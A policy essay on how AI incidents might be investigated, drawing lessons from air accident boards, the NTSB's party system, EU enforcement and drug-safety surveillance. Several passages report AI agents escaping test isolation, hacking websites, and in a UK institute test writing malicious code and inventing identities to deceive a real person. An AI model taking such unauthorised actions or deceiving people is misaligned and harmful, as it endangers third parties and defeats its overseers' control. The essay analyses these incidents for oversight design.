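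Nothing suggests this was improper, and such ties can help an investigation. An employee may share an embarrassing transcript more readily with a researcher whose judgment they trust, and Greenblatt knew the subject partly because he had worked on it with people in the industry. But it is harder to call a former co-author careless, and someone who hopes to work at a developer may soften a criticism without noticing. Shared assumptions could matter more than friendship, since people who have spent years studying whether models scheme against their developers may look harder for scheming than for bad management.

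Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work even more closely with developers, with the same access as employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is correct. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside companies on the companies' terms will come to serve developers' purposes. Both could be right, since an evaluator who spends a year inside a company will understand its systems better but will also form friendships that could bias the findings.

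Banning everyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A better rule would require investigators to disclose publicly their past employers, recent co-authors and any discussions about working for the developer, and would bar them from joining it for a year or two after the inquiry. An inquiry could also include specialists in computer security or accident research who have never worked in AI. They would need help with the transcripts, but they could judge whether a company should have acted on a security alert, and they would have no former colleagues in AI whose opinions might influence them.

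## The case for an independent public agency

An independent agency with legal powers to investigate could order a developer to preserve its records, require the developer's staff to answer questions, and publish its findings whether or not the developer agreed. It would not have to ask OpenAI for transcripts, as METR did, or accept OpenAI's limits on what it could examine. Most proposals for an AI agency borrow from the boards that investigate air accidents, which have examined powerful companies, with their help, for decades.

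### How an air accident investigation works

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the annex in 1951, and countries put it into effect through their own laws. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international federation of pilots' associations, describes the sequence:

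1. The country where the accident happened promptly notifies the countries that registered the aircraft, designed it, built it and oversee its operator.
2. It protects the evidence and keeps custody of the aircraft and its contents, including the flight recorders, for as long as investigators need them.
3. It appoints an investigator-in-charge, who starts work immediately. Each notified country may send a representative with technical advisers.
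4. If the accident has attracted wide attention, the investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days.
5. The participating countries have 30 days, or 60 if they ask, to comment on a draft of the final report. The investigators should append any comments they reject.
6. The investigators publish the final report, if possible within 12 months. If they are late, they must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

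A government can't stop an inquiry by doing nothing. If it neither investigates nor hands the job to someone else, the other countries can ask to take over, and they should go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days.

In the United States, federal law allows investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to take custody of wreckage, inspect a company's records and issue subpoenas. They also control the cockpit voice recorder, but the law lets them publish only a transcript of the relevant parts, not the recording itself.

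Air accident investigators look for causes and leave guilt and compensation to the courts. *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019), a briefing from the nonprofit European Transport Safety Council, explains why. Safety investigators need people and companies to talk about their own mistakes, but a criminal suspect has a right to stay silent and a company facing a lawsuit has a strong motive to do so. American law therefore bars lawyers from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in a claim for damages. Lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collected, so victims do not lose their case because an official inquiry took place.

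The investigators can recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the transport secretary to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. A refusal can be disastrous. In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario but landed safely. The NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, to require a better lock, but the FAA let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

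An AI agency would need its own version of each rule.

| Air accident rule | Equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Prompt notice to every country with a stake | Prompt notice to the agency, the victims and other affected governments |
| Custody of wreckage and flight recorders | An order to preserve logs, messages and the exact version of the model |
| Manufacturers' engineers as advisers | Developers' staff who rerun the model under the investigators' direction |
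| Conclusions kept out of damages claims | The same, with activity logs still open to the courts |
| Public report with rejected comments attached | The same, with a reason for each redaction |

Preserving evidence would be more urgent for an AI agency than it is in aviation, where wreckage stays in place until someone moves it. OpenAI lost some of its agents' records when their computing environments restarted. If the agency needed a week to obtain a court order, the records could be gone by then.

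### Why investigators are separate from the regulator

Congress created the NTSB in 1966 as a branch of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A 1974 law made the NTSB an independent agency. ETSC quotes Congress's reasons. The board had to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulated, review how those agencies worked and, if necessary, criticise them. Congress concluded that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other part of the government.

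The DC-10 accidents show why the agency that investigates incidents should be separate from the regulator. An FAA official who investigated the Paris crash would have had to decide whether the FAA had been right to let the manufacturer fix the door voluntarily. Similarly, an AI regulator that had approved a developer's plan for isolating test agents would have a reason to find that nobody could have foreseen their escape.

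International rules took much longer to require independence. ICAO's *Proposal for the amendment of Annex 13* (2013) reported that 54.4% of countries had no law providing for an independent accident investigator, and 26.8% had not designated an agency to investigate. It proposed that every country set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The rule is now part of Annex 13. Hong Kong, for example, created a separate authority to comply with it, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Accident/Incident Investigation*.

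ICAO's standard of independence is weaker than the one Congress set. A ministry may still supervise the investigators' budget, administration and working methods, as long as their function is separate from the regulator's. Countries that cannot afford a free-standing agency can therefore follow the rule, but the ministry can still put pressure on investigators. ICAO suggested that countries without enough money or staff share a regional investigator. This would suit AI well, since few countries could hire enough people who understand frontier models.

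### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 in other forms of transport. It manages this by letting manufacturers, operators and others help with the technical work of its investigations, an arrangement called the party system. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB decides who else may join.

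Even a much larger NTSB would need the manufacturers' help, because the engineers who designed a valve know how it should behave, which tests it passed and where the drawings are. These engineers work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and assigned one subject, such as the engines. A manufacturer or other party to the investigation can propose findings and a probable cause in writing, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its five board members vote on it. The regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, bar people who hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers from acting for a party.

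Critics object to manufacturers helping to investigate crashes, because a manufacturer may owe large damages if investigators blame its aircraft. Salon (1999) wrote that the people with "the biggest potential financial liabilities in the crash" were helping to determine its cause. Critics could point to TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators came to suspect fuel vapour in the centre tank, but Boeing told them it had no studies that would confirm or refute the theory. Boeing was later found to have studied vapour in the same tank for a military version of the 747. The NTSB still concluded in 2000 that a fuel-tank explosion had destroyed the aircraft, but its investigators had gone years without evidence that Boeing held.

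The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the system. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the system "works well under most circumstances", but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. It recommended strengthening the system and having the NTSB draw on more experts with no stake in the result. It also found that poor training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. The conflict of interest becomes more dangerous as the agency's own expertise declines, because an investigator who knows little about fuel tanks won't notice that a manufacturer's answer is incomplete.

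*INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), an article on an aviation-law website, goes much further than RAND, alleging that manufacturers had a say in promoting NTSB investigators and that the board virtually always blames the pilot. The TWA finding shows that the second charge is an exaggeration. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* noted a more moderate concern, that industry representatives were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Such lobbying is harder to police than a missing document because it leaves the facts intact and changes only their emphasis.

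Defenders reply that the parties watch one another. After a crash, the airline would usually rather blame the aircraft, and the manufacturer would rather blame the crew, so each has a reason to expose the other's omissions. The same check would have worked in the July hack, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had separate records and opposing interests. If an agent misbehaved only inside its developer's network, an AI agency could bring in an evaluator such as METR as a second party, with the right to see the same evidence.

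### How the NTSB punished Tesla and Boeing

Parties to an NTSB investigation may not release information about it without the agency's approval. This prevents a company from persuading the public of its version before investigators have finished. The NTSB can expel a party that breaks the rule.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X steering on the company's Autopilot software hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. While the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was investigating, Tesla published details from the car's records and said the driver had not been paying attention. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing the information. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because the rules would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot for more than a year. It still had to give investigators the records they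 asked for. In 2020 the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla had been partly right about the driver, but it had told the public much less about Autopilot's failings.

Boeing received a milder punishment. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and in June a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the information investigators were gathering. It also barred the company from questioning other participants at a public hearing and reported the disclosure to the Justice Department. Boeing apologised. A year later the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately, and also criticised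 the FAA's oversight.

These penalties work because a party wants to see the evidence early and keep its place in the investigation. They would probably work on an AI developer for the same reason. The Boeing finding is good evidence that a company can help an investigation without controlling the result. The criticism of the FAA is what Congress hoped for when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

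If the party rules had applied to the July hack, they would have reversed the relationship between OpenAI and its investigators. OpenAI's engineers could still have explained the transcripts and rerun the model, but the agency would have set the dates and decided what to publish. OpenAI would have needed permission to release its own account of the investigation's evidence.

### When the state has an interest

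A public agency is free of a company's interests, but it may still share the interests of its government. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767, crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. The crash was in international waters, so Egypt was responsible for the investigation, but it asked the NTSB to take over.

The two countries examined much of the same evidence and reached incompatible conclusions. The NTSB found in 2002 that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, though it did not determine why he had made them. Egypt's aviation authority rejected this and argued that a likely cause was a mechanical fault in the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Each country reached the conclusion it had a reason to prefer, since Egypt owned the airline and the United States was home to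 Boeing, which made the aircraft. The physical evidence nevertheless favours the NTSB, whose investigators tested possible elevator failures and found none that matched the flight recorder's data.

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at South Korea's Muan airport without its landing gear, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Investigators confirmed that birds had struck the aircraft, but victims' families also wanted to know why there was concrete so close to the runway. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board belonged to the transport ministry, which also oversaw airport safety. Current and former ministry officials took part in the board, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Wonyi*, and the families called the inquiry a "self-investigation".

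The government first tried to solve the problem by changing the people involved. Bernama's *South Korea Excludes Former, Current Gov Officials From Jeju Air Crash Probe* (2025) reported nine days after the crash that the transport minister would exclude current and former senior officials from the investigation. Asia Business Daily's *To Shed the Stigma of 'Self-Investigation' in the Jeju Air Disaster*, a column, objected that the ministry would keep its influence over the investigation board even without them. An aerospace professor became the board's chairman in March 2025, but this did not win the families over. When investigators prepared in July to present evidence that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, relatives protested and the board cancelled the briefing. The evidence may have been sound, but the families had no reason to trust a board that belonged to the ministry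 when it blamed the dead pilots.

By the first anniversary of the crash, a National Assembly committee had passed a bill to move the board from the transport ministry, which it has to judge, to the prime minister's office, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee vows all-out investigation*. The board would still be under the head of the cabinet to which the transport minister belongs, so the law would also need to protect the board's budget and its members' jobs.

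Meanwhile, the police began to act on the families' suspicions and searched the accident board's offices in December 2025. They had obtained a warrant because Korean law separates the board from criminal inquiries and lets it hand over internal documents only voluntarily (Asia Business Daily, *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure*). None of the board's staff was a suspect. In August 2026 the police referred seven transport ministry officials to prosecutors on suspicion of drafting and distributing false documents (Financial News, *Police refer seven Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport officials*, 2026). The police may have had good reason to search, but witnesses in the next crash investigation will know that what they tell the board could end up in a criminal file.

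ICAO approved guidance on conflicts of this kind in March 2026, mainly because of accidents that may have been deliberate attacks. A government with an actual or apparent conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite ICAO and other countries to observe. A related change makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. These changes take effect in November 2028. The main weakness of the guidance is that the government with the conflict still decides whether to hand over the investigation.

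Governments have similar interests in AI. American agencies use frontier models, and American politicians want the country's developers to stay ahead of China's. A federal investigator might therefore hesitate to publish a finding that helped foreign regulators restrict an American company. Foreign victims would have little recourse. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country with a special interest in an air accident, such as one with many citizens involved, may send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts that investigators release. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website, but no AI treaty gives Australia a similar right.

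### Proposals for an American AI agency

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and suggest safety measures. The agency would depend on a wider reporting system in which companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could also submit reports. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. An agency that relied only on voluntary reports from companies would start with the same problems. A bill introduced by a House Republican in June 2026 would provide the compulsory part of the system by requiring developers to report serious safety failures to the federal government (PYMNTS, *House Republican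 Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026).

The Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, has proposed that individual states investigate AI incidents. *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* (Fox-Sowell) describes a framework that would give them a clear process to follow when AI produces unwanted or dangerous results. States can act while Congress is deadlocked, and California already receives incident reports that a state investigator could follow up. But a frontier model is used in every state at once, so several states could investigate the same incident and reach different conclusions. CSET had warned that relying on state initiatives would probably produce inconsistent data. States could avoid some of this inconsistency by agreeing on one state to lead each investigation, as countries do under Annex 13.

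Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a federal AI Safety Board, but a Republican objection blocked his bill on 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord. Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The review board bill that followed in November was narrower.

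Warner's board would have both set safety standards and investigated incidents. Under American air safety law, the FAA writes the rules and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates crashes. Suppose the AI Safety Board had approved a standard for isolating test agents, and agents escaped from a network that met it. The board would then have to decide whether its own standard was too weak. Congress wanted to keep the NTSB out of that position in 1974.

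Supporters could answer that aviation already had a regulator when Congress made the NTSB independent, but the United States has no equivalent for AI. They could add that, with so few qualified people available, one strong body might do more good than two weak ones. This is a reasonable argument for having a single body temporarily. Even then, Congress could require an outside team to lead any inquiry where the board's own standards are in question.

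An earlier Warner bill shows how easily investigation can be left out when a standards body handles incidents. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to develop tests and best practices. Its members would include officials, independent experts and experts affiliated with AI developers, who would have to disclose their financial interests publicly and stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers. A separate part of the bill would let companies and researchers voluntarily report incidents to the standards agency. The bill's definition of a safety incident usefully includes events that materially raise the risk of harm, which would cover many near misses.

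### The European Commission as investigator

The European Commission already has some of the powers that an American agency would need. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Researchers appointed this way, from METR for example, would have a right of access even if the developer did not want to give it.

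Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed hacks by agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the Commission had no authority over such testing, because the AI Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though a company could argue that an agent's unplanned escape onto the internet was not such a test.

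If the inquiries go ahead, the Commission will be deciding whether a company broke the law, which an air accident investigation does not do. A finding against the company could cost it billions of euros, so its employees would be less likely to volunteer a mistake. The Commission also supervises these models and endorsed the code of practice that tells developers how to comply. Unlike an air accident board, it would therefore have to find fault with itself to conclude that the regulator had missed a danger or given inadequate guidance.

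Enforcement has a clear advantage over recommendations because a company cannot ignore it. A European investigation board could work alongside the Commission, as the NTSB works alongside the FAA. The board would publish the causes of an incident, and the Commission would decide separately whether to impose a penalty, using logs it obtained with its own powers.

### The UK institute's own incident

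The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, and in August 2026 it had to report an incident in its own testing. It had run agents from OpenAI and Anthropic through a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into approving it. The institute said some agents had engaged in "potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations", but no real-world harm resulted.

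The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The incident therefore raises questions not only about the models but also about whether the institute's precautions were adequate for a test in which agents could reach real people. The institute was badly placed to judge its precautions alone, because it had designed the test and would find it more awkward to report that its own safeguards were weak than that the models were dangerous.

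The institute's decision to publish and the severity of its language count in its favour. Anthropic said it would investigate with the institute. OpenAI said that both agents had broken the rules on internet access, and it promised to help improve the way such tests are run. The companies had a reason to look for faults in the test, and the institute had a reason to look for them in the models, so each could check the other. A permanent AI agency that ran its own tests would need a stronger safeguard, such as a rule that another country's institute investigates any incident during those tests.

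### Objections to a public agency

Political control is the most serious danger. The president appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, without giving a public reason. The current vice-chairman, Michael Graham, previously ran flight operations safety at the aircraft manufacturer Textron Aviation (NTSB (2026)). His experience is useful to the board, but his position also shows that people from the industry can come to lead an independent agency. Politicians also control the agency's funding. The administration requested $145 million for 2026, the same as the year before and $3 million less than Congress had authorised (NTSB (2025)).

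An AI agency would be more exposed to this pressure because a handful of AI companies are now so important to the economy and national security. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders help only if courts enforce them. Congress could also require the agency to open an inquiry whenever an incident meets published criteria, so that a president who wanted to protect a company would have to break the law openly. Funding the agency several years in advance would make it harder to punish it quietly through budget cuts.

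The agency would also struggle to pay its staff. Most federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay their best researchers many times that. Congress could exempt the agency from the normal federal pay scale, as it has done for financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but its salaries would still be lower than the developers'. Under the party system, developers' engineers would assist with investigations, so the agency could employ fewer specialists. But if it relied entirely on those engineers, it would repeat the weakness RAND found at the NTSB and be unable to tell when they had left something out.

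Secrecy is a problem even in aviation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that accidents in conflict zones, or those involving defence or intelligence, account for a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. AI investigations could face the same problem, because many incidents involve hacking methods that others could copy from a detailed account, and the models involved may also do classified work. Warner's earlier bill would let its board close any session that concerned threat information or companies' proprietary information, which could cover almost all of its important discussions. An agency could reduce this secrecy by publishing the basic facts within 30 days, as air investigators do, and letting a judge or an inspector general review what it withheld.

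Some critics fear that a single body would become too powerful, but an agency that could only find facts and make recommendations would pose much less of a threat than one that could also block models. A draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If one agency held such powers and also investigated incidents, a developer might conceal a near miss for fear of losing a product, and a hostile administration could use an investigation to threaten a company it disliked. The investigating agency would still need strong powers to obtain evidence, and another body would have to decide whether a model could stay on the market.

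## The case for splitting the work: the example of drug safety

Different bodies can handle different parts of an investigation. For medicines already on sale, the manufacturer gathers reports of harm, a public authority judges them, and independent researchers can check the work of both. Supporters of a split would handle AI incidents the same way. The developer would collect the evidence because it has the logs, and an agency with no product to defend would decide what the evidence meant. Air accident boards also use companies' knowledge, but they lead each investigation themselves. Drug regulators receive millions of reports a year, so they have to leave the first stage to the companies. An AI agency would have to do the same if it faced tens of thousands of incidents.

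Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines already in use. Regulators need it because the trials that companies run before approval are too small and too short to reveal rare harms. Of the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later left the market for safety reasons, received a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label), or prompted an FDA safety announcement.

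### One report, from patient to label

In the training talk *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, FDA safety evaluator Kim gives the example of a 60-year-old man who takes "Drug X" for a skin infection. Two weeks later he goes to hospital with bruises and a nosebleed. His count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, has fallen to about a twentieth of the normal minimum. His doctors stop the drug, and five days later the count is back to normal.

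Suppose one of the doctors tells the manufacturer. If the reaction is serious and the drug's label does not already mention it, the company must send the report to the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that its drug was responsible. The company sends less urgent reports in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The EU allows 15 days for any serious reaction and 90 days for milder ones that occur in the EU. The doctor could instead report directly to the FDA, but about 95% of American reports arrive through manufacturers.

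The report then joins a database that receives more than two million others each year, most of them unconfirmed. In another FDA talk, *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, De warns that many are duplicates and that a report does not prove the drug caused the harm. FDA staff therefore look for a safety signal, information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, or a known harm in a new or worse form.

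One way to find signals is to calculate a proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link Drug X to low platelets, and b is the number that link it to anything else. c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. If low platelets appear in 3% of the reports about Drug X and in 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 6, and someone should take a closer look. The ratio uses only counts of reports, not the number of people who took the drug, so it doesn't measure how common the harm is. A lawsuit or a television programme can also raise it by prompting more people to report.

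For a closer look, FDA staff put together a case series. They define the condition precisely, search the database and medical journals for matching patients, and read the cases one by one. They check whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, went away when the patient stopped, and came back if the patient started again. They also consider whether higher doses did more harm and whether another illness or medicine could explain the harm. The man's report is useful because his platelet count was normal before treatment and recovered afterwards. Kim contrasts it with a report that would be almost worthless, in which a male patient took Drug X and developed low platelets on an unknown date.

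In the EU, the signal goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), whose members are mostly experts from national regulators. For medicines with EU-wide approval, a second committee then gives its opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. In the United States, FDA staff decide, sometimes after consulting a committee of outside advisers. The staff can change the label, write to doctors, order the company to do another study or, rarely, have the drug taken off the market.

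Most signals lead to no action. According to Citeline, a news service for the drug industry, European officials assessed 26,000 potential signals in the PRAC's first six years, and the committee made 453 recommendations. Just over half were for label changes. The agency's officials said the system was performing well, though they were judging their own work.

One good report can be enough to change a drug's label. In September 2024 the FDA added a warning of liver injury to the label of Veozah, a menopause drug, after reviewing the case of a single patient who had taken it for about 40 days (FDA, 2024). It upgraded this to a boxed warning in December.

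### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see far more of this system than they will see of AI incidents under state laws, because California and New York plan to publish only totals. In March 2026 the FDA opened a public database that shows new reports as they come in. Earlier systems published them quarterly. The FDA also publishes a list of the signals it is still studying. By June, according to *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* (FDA, 2026), the agency was considering whether to act on reports of an immune disorder that lowers platelets after injections of Beyfortus, which protects infants from a respiratory virus. A researcher who disagrees with the FDA's eventual decision can look at many of the same reports.

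Researchers can't check reports that nobody sends. A former FDA official told a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the agency generally assumed it heard of only one harmful event in ten. That estimate is about two decades old. The reports that do arrive may also lack detail. *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring* (Drug Topics, 2015) described a study by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit, which found that incomplete reports from manufacturers were hampering safety monitoring. A company can obey the 15-day rule and still send a report like Kim's useless example.

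### The reports Roche did not assess

In early 2012 British inspectors made a routine visit to the UK headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche. During the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports, including 15,161 of deaths, that it had never assessed as possible side effects. The reports came from a Roche programme that helped American patients with insurance and payment. The programme recorded every patient death, whatever the cause, and many of the patients had cancer or other serious illnesses. The European Medicines Agency (2012), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, said it did not know whether Roche's medicines had caused any of the deaths and ordered the company to assess every report. Inspectors also found problems with how Roche had handled about 23,000 other suspected reactions and 600 from clinical trials.

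In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency announced that the PRAC had reviewed the additional data and found no important new safety concerns. The review covered 19 medicines with EU-wide approval and many others approved by individual countries, and none of them had to be used differently as a result. This was good news for patients, but it does little to excuse Roche, which could not have known the reports raised no such concerns without reading them.

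Punishing the company was much harder. In October 2012 the agency opened a case that could have led to a fine of up to 5% of Roche's annual EU sales. In the London High Court judgment *Roche v SOS for Health*, Carr (2014) noted that this seemed to be the first investigation under the EU's penalty rules and that the agency had no inspectors of its own. It relied on the British regulator, whose inspectors returned in late 2013 after Roche's American subsidiary had found another 1.2 million records from the same programme.

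Roche sued over that second visit. It argued that the inspectors had been gathering evidence for the penalty case without saying so, and that with proper warning it could have consulted lawyers and used its right to silence. It told the court that companies normally cooperate with routine inspections and accept the findings without argument, partly in the hope of influencing the tone of the report. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2015 that the inspectors had acted lawfully, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015). But Roche's complaint illustrates a drawback of using the same inspectors to learn about a failure and to help punish it, which is that the next company may answer their questions through a lawyer.

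The European Commission closed the case in December 2017, after more than five years, without imposing a penalty. It was satisfied with Roche's repairs to its system, and the company had accepted all the inspectors' findings (European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*).

Splitting the work did expose the failure, because a public body had the right to enter the company and examine its records. Outside researchers would have struggled to find it, because the evidence was in the company's files. Doctors may have reported some of the same cases directly to European regulators, but in 2012 the European Medicines Agency did not know whether they had. However, the discovery depended on the timing of a routine visit, and the outcome gave other companies little reason to fear a fine.

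### Rosiglitazone and the meaning of adjudication

Outsiders played a bigger part in the dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials, many of them from a register that GSK had opened after a legal settlement. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug. GSK answered with RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people that compared rosiglitazone with older treatments. It found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart disease.

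Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, so a doctor who had read about the danger might have been quicker to diagnose a heart attack in someone on rosiglitazone. GSK tried to prevent this bias with adjudication, in which reviewers classify events without knowing facts that might sway them. Two physicians who did not know which drug the patient had taken separately read each case file and decided whether it described a heart attack. If they disagreed, a committee decided.

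Adjudicators can't correct for events they never see. In 2010, when European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market and the FDA severely restricted it, FDA officials suspected that some of RECORD's events had not reached the adjudicators (MDedge). They ordered GSK to commission a new review, and GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute.

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke team worked. A computer program searched the trial's records for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke. Staff then read the case forms and found 77 suspected events that the program had missed. After removing duplicates and false alarms, they had 2,210 events to classify. They blacked out the name of the drug and gave each file to two physicians, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements.

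The table compares the two sets of results. A hazard ratio above 1 means the event happened at a higher rate among people taking rosiglitazone, and the range in brackets shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Event | Original hazard ratio | Duke's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke, or death from a cardiovascular or unknown cause | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
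| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The two teams of reviewers often disagreed about individual patients. Both classified the cause of 251 deaths, and they agreed on only 199 (79%). When a patient with cancer died and the file had no recent information, the original reviewers tended to attribute the death to cancer, while Duke's recorded the cause as unknown. The trial's rules counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular, so Duke's team counted 184 cardiovascular deaths, compared with 131 originally. The extra deaths were split almost equally between the two groups of patients, so the comparison between the groups hardly changed.

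GSK paid for the review, supplied the data, commented on the plan and checked the manuscript for accuracy. Mahaffey had received research grants and consulting fees from GSK, and three of his co-authors had sat on RECORD's original steering committee. But the FDA had ordered the review and commented on the plan before work began. The physicians also made their classifications without knowing which patients had taken rosiglitazone, so a biased reviewer would have found it hard to favour the drug. These safeguards make the classifications believable despite the payment.

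They do much less for the underlying data. Many of the hospitals' research teams had broken up by the time Duke contacted them, and some countries did not allow access to the records. The team found only 328 more years of patient follow-up, which brought the total to 25,833. Its physicians judged that 35% of the events had too little information for a confident decision. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge they could not know how many events the original doctors had failed to report. There was some reason to worry about what GSK passed on, because in 2012 the company pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data about Avandia.

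The review changed policy but did not end the disagreement over the drug's safety. In June 2013 most of the FDA's advisers favoured easing or lifting the restrictions, but five voted to keep them and one to take the drug off the market (Drug Topics' *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*). According to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*, the advisers now trusted the trial but were still uncertain about the risk to the heart. Duke's figures could not rule out a 59% increase in heart attacks. The FDA later replaced its limits on distribution with training for prescribers. A larger trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received might have settled the question, but the FDA had stopped it in 2010.

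### Regulators that depend on industry fees

A public judge may have its own conflict of interest. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA a fee with most applications for new drugs, and in return the agency has promised to meet review deadlines. Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* in 2022 that industry fees supplied 65% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, 86% of the British regulator's budget and 89% of the European Medicines Agency's. Critics say regulators have come to treat the companies as customers.

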